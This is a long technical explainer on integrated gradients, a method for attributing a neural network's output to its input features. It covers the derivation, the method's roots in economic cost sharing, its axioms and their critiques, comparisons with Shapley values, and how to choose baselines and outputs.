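# Integrated gradients: explaining predictions, training models and auditing them with path-averaged gradients

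## What integrated gradients computes

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a machine-learning model's output among the features of its input. Given a photograph and a classifier's score for "fireboat", it returns one number per pixel for how much that pixel raised or lowered the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), researchers at Google, introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It applies to any model whose output has a computable slope with respect to its inputs, including nearly every neural network, and it doesn't change the model.

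A list of numbers of this kind is called an attribution, and it always rests on a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame an outcome on some cause, they have in mind how things would have gone without it. For a model, a reference input called the baseline represents that absence, such as an all-black image for an object recogniser. The attribution divides up the difference between the model's output at the actual input and its output at the baseline. The output is a single number. An image classifier usually computes one score per class, called the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. An attribution can be computed for either the logit or the probability of a class.

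Engineers have long debugged linear models by inspecting the coefficients, or each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value. A deep network has no single coefficient for each feature, and attributions are an attempt to supply a comparable list. Sundararajan and colleagues had several uses in mind. An eye specialist could see which parts of an image led a network to its grade for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina, and weigh a borderline case accordingly. A developer could look for faulty associations. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, the attributions mostly fell on sensible phrases, such as "how many" for a number, but they also showed the name "charles" pushing the network towards "yes or no".

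### Why the gradient at the input misleads

The gradient of a model contains one slope per feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. In a linear model, the slopes are the coefficients. A natural first attempt at attribution for a deep network is therefore to take the gradient at the input (the raw gradient) and multiply each slope by the feature's value, or by its difference from the baseline.

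Sundararajan and colleagues show how this fails with a model of one variable,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Take 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and x is the only thing that changed, so x must be responsible for all of it. Yet the raw gradient at x = 2 is 0, because the function is flat there, and any attribution built by multiplying that gradient comes out as 0 too.

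This levelling-off is called saturation, and it is common in real networks. In an earlier paper, *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled each of thirty random photographs from black to full brightness and recorded the score that Inception, a 22-layer image classifier, gave to its top class. The score flattened for every image, and for most of them by a fifth of full brightness. The scores before softmax flattened too, so softmax, which squeezes its results into the range from 0 to 1, is not the only cause. Saturation can also happen when a network is not confident. In the tutorial on the method from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the probability of "fireboat" for a photograph of one levels off at only about 40% over the last two-fifths of the way from black.

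For a photograph that Inception labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, the pixels with the largest raw gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out that background to check whether the network relied on it. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the background had been irrelevant. They guess that gradients for important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well, which would make saturation a by-product of a good model.

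Attributions from raw gradients can also add up to more than the actual change in the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm whose spending is the product of the amount it buys, the foreign price and the exchange rate. Between two quarters, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each variable's change by its slope at the final values attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate, for a total of 130.5.

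### The formula

Both failures have the same source: a slope measured at one end of a journey says little about the rest of it. Integrated gradients measures the slope all the way along. For feature i it is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the model's output, x the input and x′ the baseline. The number α runs from 0 to 1 and gives the position on the straight line from baseline to input. If the baseline is black, α = 0.5 gives the same photograph at half brightness. The expression in square brackets is the slope for feature i at that point. Since α covers an interval of length one, the integral is the mean of those slopes. A program approximates it by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. The factor in front is the displacement, the change in feature i from baseline to input.

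In the one-variable example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its mean is ½. Multiplying this by the displacement of 2 gives 1, which is the whole rise. The same calculation for the firm's spending gives about 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate, which sum to the full change of 86.

The path-averaged gradient is the mean of the slopes between baseline and input. It describes how strongly the model responds to a feature over that stretch. Multiplying it by the feature's displacement from the baseline gives integrated gradients, which describes how much of the change in output that feature accounts for. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), which applies the method to a logit, writes it this way, as a vector of displacements multiplied entry by entry with an averaged gradient.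 Other sources distinguish the two quantities less carefully. The code in TensorFlow's tutorial, for example, uses the name "integrated gradients" first for the average and then for the product.

The difference matters whenever a feature has the same value in the baseline and the input. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature has a path-averaged gradient of ½ and a displacement of 1, so each gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets an attribution of 1 and the first gets 0. The first feature's path-averaged gradient is still ½, but its displacement is 0. Both results are valid, but for different comparisons, which is why the choice of baseline needs care.

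The path-averaged gradient also has different units from integrated gradients. It is measured in output per unit of the feature, so converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes it. The conversion changes the displacement by the inverse factor, so their product, integrated gradients, stays the same and is in the units of the model's output. This puts the attributions for an age in years and an income in dollars on the same scale, unlike their path-averaged gradients.

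### Why the shares add up

That the shares came to exactly 1 and exactly 86 above was no accident. The property is completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. It takes a few lines of calculus to derive. Write the output along the line as a function of α alone,

g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)),

so that g(0) is the output at the baseline and g(1) the output at the input. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in g is the integral of its slope:

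F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα

As α increases, every feature moves at once, feature i at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The chain rule adds up their effects:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

Put the second line into the first and integrate term by term. Each displacement is constant and comes out in front of its integral, and what remains is the formula for integrated gradients, summed over the features:

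F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x)

The derivation also shows why the formula includes the displacement, which is the speed at which the feature changes along the path. It also shows why the average must be unweighted. If some parts of the line count more than others, as in the weighted variants that *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) discusses, the attributions generally no longer sum to the change in output.

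The proof in the 2017 paper assumes only that F is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase function is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so its averaged slope would account for none of the rise. Lerma and Lucas repair the proof by requiring that the function be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its steepness is bounded, and that it have a gradient at almost every point of the line being used. Common deep networks meet the first condition, but the second can fail on some lines. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, so it has no gradient at any point on a path along that diagonal.

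### From telephone bills to neural networks

Economists encountered the same kink decades earlier. In *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) use max(x₁, x₂) as a cautionary example because they were allocating shipping costs with the formula now called integrated gradients.

The idea came out of game theory, where the Shapley value assigns each player a number for what taking part in a game is worth to that player. In a research memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Aumann and Shapley (1968) began to extend it to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually, as a model for mass phenomena in economics. Their book *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974) set out the full theory. The first practical use was in telephone billing. Cornell University bought telephone service in bulk and had to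 bill many small users for it, and in 1978 Billera, Heath and Raanan treated the problem as one of these infinite games. According to the abstract of *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, the rates had to be "fair" and had to cover all costs. The second requirement is completeness applied to costs. According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), two pairs of economists had by 1982 restated the theory without games, as a rule for setting prices from a cost function.

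Samet and colleagues explain that rule intuitively by picturing production growing from zero to its final level, with all goods in fixed proportion. At every instant, each good is charged its current marginal cost, which is the cost of producing a little more of it. The average of those charges is the good's price per unit. In neural network terms, this price is the path-averaged gradient with a baseline of zero, and the price times the quantity, which is the good's share of the total cost, is its integrated gradient. Charging every good its final marginal cost instead, which corresponds to using the raw gradient, does not break even. In one of their shipping examples, it would collect 40,100 to cover a cost of 20,300.

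Sun and Sundararajan extended the idea from cost sharing to attribution in general. They let the variables start from any value instead of zero demand, and they allowed functions that decrease as well as increase, so a share could be negative. Deep networks require both changes. However, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that the economists' theorems assume smooth costs that never decrease, so their results about which methods are possible do not automatically apply to deep networks.

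In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues identified two faults in existing attribution methods. Raw gradients and two related methods, deconvolutional networks and guided back-propagation, can assign zero to a feature that changed the output. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid this by using a baseline and passing finite differences, instead of slopes, back through the network layer by layer. But the chain rule does not hold for finite differences, so the result can depend on how the network is wired. The 2017 paper shows two small networks that compute the same function but receive different attributions from both methods. Integrated gradients avoids both faults by combining a baseline with true gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from requirements that rule out these faults, along with several others, because they had found no experiment that could distinguish a bad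 attribution from a faithful attribution of a badly behaved model.

### Three uses

The original use of integrated gradients, explaining a single prediction, has spread well beyond photographs. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026) applies the method to a detector of places where streams of solar wind meet, partly because it satisfies completeness and partly because perturbation methods such as SHAP need too much computation on long sequences of measurements. Computation was also the deciding reason for using integrated gradients in *Deep Learning Volumetric Segmentation for Prediction of Cavity Geometry* (2026), a study of underground mining.

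Developers can also use attributions during training. Because attributions are computed from the model's gradients, a term that depends on them can be added to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Lundstrom and colleagues cite 2021 work by Erion and others that did this to improve both the attributions and the model's robustness. Some training methods use only the path-averaged gradient, as a steadier substitute for the raw gradient.

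The third use is auditing a finished model, and the 2017 paper gives an early example. In a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a given biological target, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions even though they had different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically, whatever they were attached to.

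## Deciding whether it answers the question asked

People usually want an attribution to help answer another question, such as whether a model relies on a hospital's watermark in an X-ray, what a rejected loan applicant should change, or why one patient's risk score is higher than a typical patient's. Integrated gradients suits some of these questions and not others. The case for it rests on axioms, which are properties that Sundararajan and colleagues thought an attribution method should have. The axioms are precise enough to show what the method does and doesn't provide.

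### What the axioms guarantee

| Axiom | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. | Two loan applications differ only in income and score differently, so income gets credit. |
| Sensitivity (b), or "dummy" | A feature that never affects the output gets zero. | Postcode gets zero if changing it makes no difference for any applicant. |
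| Implementation invariance | Models with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions. | A network computing x + x and one computing 2x get the same result. |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions. | A feature with 0.2 in one network and 0.4 in another gets 0.3 in their average. |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to the change in output. | The score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the attributions sum to 0.8. |
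| Symmetry preservation | Two interchangeable features with equal values in the input, and equal values in the baseline, get equal attributions. | In a model of x₁ + x₂, both features go from 0 to 1 and get the same share. |

Integrated gradients satisfies all six. Most of them follow directly from the formula, which uses only the function's slopes and averages them. Sensitivity (a) follows from completeness, because when only one feature differs between the input and the baseline, the others get zero and that feature gets the whole change in output.

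Implementation invariance applies only to models that compute the same function, which is a much stricter condition than being equally accurate. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of neural networks that classify electrocardiograms, networks trained on the same data with different random seeds all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. This doesn't violate the axiom, since the networks computed different functions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, so some instability of this kind is unavoidable. As a remedy, it proposes averaging the attributions over an ensemble of models. Someone who wants to learn about the heart rather than one particular network should therefore expect to train several networks.

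Sensitivity (b) is also narrower than it seems, because it applies only to features that have no effect anywhere. A feature that matters near the baseline but has no effect near the actual input can still get a large attribution.

### The uniqueness argument

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the axioms leave only one natural choice. Their argument starts from a broader family, the path methods. A path method follows some route γ(t) from the baseline at t = 0 to the input at t = 1, and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes:

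Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(t)) / ∂xᵢ] × γᵢ′(t) dt

Here γᵢ′(t) is the rate at which feature i changes along the path. On the straight line this rate is constant, and the formula reduces to integrated gradients. Every path gives attributions with the same sum, but the split among features depends on the path. For F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight line splits the credit evenly, as shown earlier. If x₁ moves first and x₂ second, the product stays at 0 until x₂ moves, so x₂ gets all the credit. The opposite order gives all of it to x₁.

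The argument then has two steps. First, path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues took this from Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing. Second, the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) instead fixes the path in advance. Its axioms then allow only the formula above, so the only choices left are the path and its endpoints.

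The proof of the second step works by contradiction. Lightly tidied, it goes as follows. Take a baseline of all zeros, an input of all ones, and a path on which no feature ever turns back. On the straight line, all features are equal at every moment. Any other path must have a stretch on which some feature xᵢ is ahead of another, xⱼ. Let a be their common value at the start of that stretch and b their common value at the end. Now choose a function that responds only to this stretch:

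f = (xᵢ − a)(xⱼ − a), where values below a count as a and values above b count as b.

Swapping xᵢ and xⱼ leaves f unchanged, and both features go from 0 to 1, so a symmetry-preserving method must give them equal shares. On a plot with xᵢ on the horizontal axis and xⱼ on the vertical, the stretch runs from the corner (a, a) of a square to the opposite corner (b, b), and it stays below the diagonal because xᵢ is larger than xⱼ. The slope of f with respect to xᵢ is xⱼ − a, so the credit for xᵢ is the area of the square below the path. The credit for xⱼ is the rest of the square, which is larger, so the path can't preserve symmetry.

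### What went wrong, and the repairs

Both steps have gaps. Friedman's theorem, like the economists' other theorems, covers only costs that never fall. It also rules out negative shares, which attributions for networks must allow. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that allowing negative shares also admits paths that double back. These paths satisfy all the axioms in the first step, but Friedman's theorem excludes them.

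The problem appears for F = x₁x₂ if the path first goes around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The attributions are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, but x₁ gets a negative attribution even though increasing x₁ never lowers F anywhere in the square.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the first step by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It says that if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output, no attribution may be negative. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and this axiom are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never reverse direction in any feature. A mixture of several paths therefore satisfies the same axioms as a single path. The result extends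 to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along kinks. The same objection applied to two other published uniqueness claims that had also borrowed cost-sharing theorems.

Lerma and Lucas identified the gap in the second step. Symmetry preservation constrains a method only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method can follow the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others, and still satisfy the axiom. The proof above doesn't exclude this, since it considers only the path from all zeros to all ones. In a photograph, most pairs of pixels have different values, so the axiom does little to constrain the method.

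Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved four new uniqueness results. Each adds something that the 2017 list lacked:

1. Among methods that use one path without turning back, only integrated gradients preserves symmetry and is also unaffected by a change of units. Indifference to units forces the path to keep the same shape for every baseline and input, which closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found.
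2. Only integrated gradients satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, indifference to units and proportionality. Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Each share must then be proportional to the feature's value, just as investors might split a return according to the dollars they put in.
3. Only integrated gradients satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and symmetric monotonicity. Under this last axiom, if one feature's slope is never greater than another's, its attribution per unit of displacement can't be greater either. The comparison may be between features of two different models. ReLU networks need either non-decreasing positivity as well or an adapted version of the axiom.
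4. Only integrated gradients divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents and extends this rule continuously to functions built from such products. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero, x₁ gets 100/101 of the change and x₂ gets 1/101.

These results are sound, but a user still has to accept their premises. The first result assumes a single path, which excludes averages over several paths without any reason to think they would be worse. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. In the third result, the attribution per unit of displacement is the path-averaged gradient, so symmetric monotonicity comes close to describing the method it is meant to justify. The fourth result holds for functions that equal their own power series, and it extends to ReLU networks only as limits of smoothed versions.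 All four results take the baseline as given. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and they recommend using the less common axioms to help decide when integrated gradients is appropriate.

How much this choice matters depends on how curved the model is. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that any attribution satisfying completeness, sensitivity (b), linearity and a continuity condition equals the gradient times the displacement plus a remainder bounded by the model's curvature. If the slopes barely change along the line, their average is close to any one of them, so integrated gradients gives nearly the same result as the gradient times the displacement. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms are too restrictive and that methods satisfying them may share the known faults of gradient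 times input. But their bound is very loose for a sharply curved model with many features, so the attributions from these methods could still differ widely.

### Moving features together or one at a time

The main alternative to integrated gradients is the Shapley value. The version Sundararajan and colleagues call Shapley–Shubik also compares an input with a single baseline, but it switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order. It then averages the change that each feature causes. This is an average of path methods, with one path per order, so it satisfies all the axioms in the table above.

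Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line, the features have the values α and 3α, so x₁ is always the smaller one. The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ throughout, and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). For Shapley–Shubik there are two orders:

- If x₁ switches first, the minimum stays at 0, and the later switch of x₂ raises it to 1. All the credit goes to x₂.
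- If x₂ switches first, the minimum stays at 0, and x₁ gets all the credit.

The average is (1/2, 1/2).

Suppose that x₁ counts left shoes, x₂ counts right shoes and the output is the number of pairs. Integrated gradients identifies which shoes limited production as both stocks grew in proportion from zero to their final size. That was always the left shoes, so they get all the credit. Shapley–Shubik measures how much each stock adds, on average, when the two arrive whole and in random order. Neither stock makes any pairs without the other, so they split the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective", which seems right only if the purpose of the numbers is left unspecified.

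You can't tell from either result what would happen if one stock changed now. Integrated gradients gives the right shoes an attribution of 0, but throwing them all away would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Buying another right shoe would change nothing, even though Shapley–Shubik gives the right shoes half the credit.

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients agree for many models. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) show that the two methods coincide when each feature contributes separately and for plain products such as x₁x₂x₃. They differ for x₁x₂². With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), Shapley gives each feature 1/2, while integrated gradients gives x₁ 1/3 and x₂ 2/3. In simulations with ReLU networks fitted to 10,000 data points, Feng and colleagues found that the differences were not excessively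 large. They favour Shapley for tabular data because it also works for decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

For images, the amount of computation favors integrated gradients over the Shapley calculation. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and switching them from baseline to input one at a time, in even a single order, takes 10,000 evaluations of the network. The Shapley calculation also feeds the network mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in its training data.

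### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The shoe example shows that a feature with zero attribution can still be relevant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2024) proves a general result about this kind of failure. It concerns what a user can infer about whether a model's output rises, falls or changes at all when one feature changes within some distance of its present value. The result covers every method that is "complete and linear", including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods.

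Their "linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. This is different from the 2017 linearity axiom. Together with completeness, their condition implies that if only one feature affects the output, its attribution must be the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, regardless of the function's shape between those points or around the input.

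Suppose two credit models depend only on income, and both give a score of 0.2 at a baseline income of zero and 0.65 to an applicant who earns $50,000. Income gets an attribution of 0.45 in both. At $50,000, the score is still rising with income in the first model, but in the second it peaked at $45,000 and is falling. An applicant who took the positive attribution as advice to earn more would raise their score under the first model and lower it under the second.

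The proof generalises this example. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both, because the model's output at the baseline is free to vary. A user who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell two behaviours apart. Bilodeau and colleagues state this as a limit on any rule the user applies to the attribution. In the worst case, the chance of recognising one behaviour plus the chance of recognising the other is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

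The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline lies outside the range of that variation. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and for them the attribution does reveal the direction of the effect.

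Saturation is the simplest case. In the earlier one-variable example, integrated gradients correctly attributes the whole rise in the output to x. But at x = 2 a small change in x has no effect, and the raw gradient of 0 correctly measures this, even though it doesn't explain how the output reached its current value.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead for real models. Bilodeau and colleagues give one average-case result, for models of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For between a quarter and a half of these models, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope there. This holds when the baseline values average to zero, but not for every baseline that the printed statement allows. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.9, the signs disagree for only about 1% of models. The error rate therefore depends heavily on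 how far the baseline is from the input.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and took twenty test inputs. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its spread in each direction and recorded the output. They then checked whether attributions could predict the better direction of change, and whether they could identify features to which the output was unusually responsive. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. A baseline of zeros, which was the average of the rescaled tabular data, generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum. The raw gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but often failed too, and no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features, and few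 people use a heatmap to predict the effect of one pixel.

Integrated gradients satisfies both of the properties named in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, but the inference from its attribution to the model's behaviour fails. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together. Fokkema et al. (2023) did prove a conflict of that kind, showing that no single attribution method can always point towards a change that achieves the desired outcome and also remain stable under small changes to the input. The conflict arises where the best change switches from one direction to another, and integrated gradients is among their counterexamples.

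In response to the impossibility theorems, *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method that deliberately gives up completeness, while Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user must already know about the model. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some predictions on other inputs that the original prediction left possible. By this standard, even the raw gradient is uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because a function can have any slope at one point and behave differently very close by. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help. The gradient becomes informative once the user knows a limit on how steep the function is and how fast its slope can change. Günther and colleagues prove nothing about integrated gradients specifically, but their proposal to publish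 a guarantee about the model's smoothness along with the attribution is relevant to it. They also accept that explanations without such guarantees are useful for debugging and exploration, where a wrong lead does little harm.

### Choosing between attribution and intervention

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model. To find out whether the output changes with a feature, one can change the feature and check the output. This method has guarantees if the model's steepness has a known limit, but it takes many evaluations when features can act in combination. For ten features and a steepness of at most 1, about 20,000 evaluations give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%.

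| Question | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| What accounts for the difference between this score and the score of a meaningful reference case? | Integrated gradients, with that case as the baseline |
| Where should a developer start looking for a fault? | Integrated gradients, followed by a direct test of each suspicion |
| How much does each feature add when features arrive whole, in random order? | Shapley values |
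| How does the output respond to a minute change? | The raw gradient |
| Would the prediction survive without the watermark? | Replace the watermark and run the model again |
| What should an applicant change to get a different decision? | Run the model on the changes the applicant could actually make |
| Which measurements are related to the disease? | Analysis of the data, since an attribution describes only the model |

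For the last question, a correct attribution can still mislead. Suppose one measurement contains a disease signal plus noise from the instrument, and a second contains only the same noise. A good model subtracts the second from the first. The second measurement has no statistical relation to the disease, but the model uses it to remove the noise, so integrated gradients gives it a non-zero attribution. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and lists integrated gradients among the many methods that assign them importance. Neither the attribution nor running the model on altered inputs shows whether treating the patient would change the outcome, which depends on causes in the world.

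Direct intervention can mislead too, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned, because an altered image may score lower simply for being unlike anything the network has seen. Replacement values should therefore be plausible, and features that normally change together should be changed together. When there are too many features to test, an attribution can supply a shortlist, but a feature shouldn't be left off just because its attribution is zero, as the example of the right shoes showed.

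## Choosing the output, the baseline and the number of steps

Computing integrated gradients requires choosing an output to explain, a baseline to compare the input with, and a number of points at which to average the gradients. The output and the baseline determine what the attributions explain, while the number of points affects only how accurately they are computed.

### Which output to explain

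For a classifier, the usual candidates are a class's logit and its probability, and the two can rank features differently. Suppose a model of animal photographs has two features, fur (x₁) and slit pupils (x₂), and two classes with these logits:

- cat: 4x₁ + 2x₂
- dog: 4x₁

Both features go from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the input. For the cat logit, fur gets an attribution of 4 and slit pupils get 2. But fur raises the dog logit by just as much, so it has no effect on the probability of "cat", which depends only on the difference between the logits. That probability rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and slit pupils get an attribution of 0.38, the whole increase.

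The same holds for any number of classes. If y stands for the logits and p for the probabilities, the slope of class c's probability is

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c × Σ_b p_b × (∂y_c/∂xᵢ − ∂y_b/∂xᵢ)

A feature therefore gets credit for raising the logit of class c only to the extent that it raises the other logits less. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a matching result for Grad-CAM, a method that makes coarse heatmaps from a network's internal feature maps. The Grad-CAM heatmap for a probability is the target class's logit heatmap minus the other classes' logit heatmaps. A logit heatmap lacks this subtraction and can highlight a region that belongs to another class.

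Lerma and Lucas argue for explaining probabilities rather than logits in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). Training normally sets targets for a classifier's probabilities, not its logits, so they regard the logits as an intermediate step. Logits are also partly arbitrary, because adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change every logit attribution.

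Some experimental evidence supports explaining logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests attribution methods on models with backdoors, which are planted triggers that control the prediction. Methods that integrate gradients did better when they explained logits, while the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities. Logits are also easier to compute with because they avoid the flattening that softmax adds. But Sundararajan and colleagues defined their method for outputs between 0 and 1, and for a translation system they explained the probability of each piece of the translated sentence separately.

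The choice between the probability and the logit depends on what the user wants to know, so the benchmark can't settle it. The probability is better for explaining why the model preferred one class to all the others, while the logit is better for finding what counted as evidence for a class, even if it counted for other classes too. For "why a cat and not a dog?", the difference between the cat and dog logits is a better output than the probability or a single logit.

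### What the baseline stands for

Sundararajan and colleagues gave two conditions for a good baseline. The model's score for it should be near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output and can be explained without mentioning the baseline. The baseline should also contain no signal. A low score doesn't ensure this, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until a network scores it at zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions for a photograph of an elephant would partly reflect the microscope.

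For images, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a black image as the baseline. Random noise also meets both conditions, but black gave cleaner pictures of edges. For text, the paper replaces each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with a vector of zeros. No real word has this embedding. The paper's justification is that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a completely unimportant word would have an embedding of zero. In the translation system, the baseline keeps the embeddings of the markers for the start and end of the sentence and sets the rest to zero.

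*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the near-zero condition. An object detector outputs the positions of boxes around objects, and a black image doesn't bring those numbers near zero. The paper proposes ignoring the output when choosing a baseline and allowing any input, provided that users read the attribution as explaining the difference in output between the input and the baseline. Completeness supports this, since it holds for every baseline. The near-zero condition can also conflict with neutrality, because in a model with two classes, a baseline with a probability near zero for "diseased" has a probability near one for "healthy".

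### The blind spot of a fixed baseline

As shown earlier, a feature gets no credit if its value is the same in the baseline and the input. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get no credit, however much the model depends on them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts do not show up in the attribution map. A baseline of another colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

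The same problem can be more serious in tabular data. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a model that has correctly learned that low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient whose blood sugar is 0. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the patient's high risk, even though that level would be fatal. A programmer can also use an unintended baseline by accident. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour before passing a picture to the network, so an array of zeros at that stage represents a uniform grey or brownish image instead of a black one.

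Sturmfels and colleagues compare several replacements for a constant image. The table adds the average of the data, another common choice.

| Baseline | What the comparison removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | All content | Pixels of that colour get no credit |
| Blurred copy of the input | Fine detail | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Each pixel moved as far as possible from its value | Little, since the result resembles a negative | Retains much information about the input |
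| Uniform random noise | All structure | Some pixels match the noise by chance and get almost no credit |
| The input plus random noise | Some detail | As above, and the result depends on the amount of noise |
| Average of the data | Whatever distinguishes this case from the average | The average may be a case that never occurs |
| Many examples from the data | Whatever distinguishes this case from real ones | Needs more computation |

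*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) illustrates the problem with using an average as the baseline, taking the mean state of the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that form a simplified model of convection. The system's states trace two lobes, and all three variables got little importance near the centre between them. They would get little importance there even if the model relied on them, because their values are close to the baseline. According to the paper, an explicit baseline helps to state the question, but a mean state may never occur, particularly in data with many variables.

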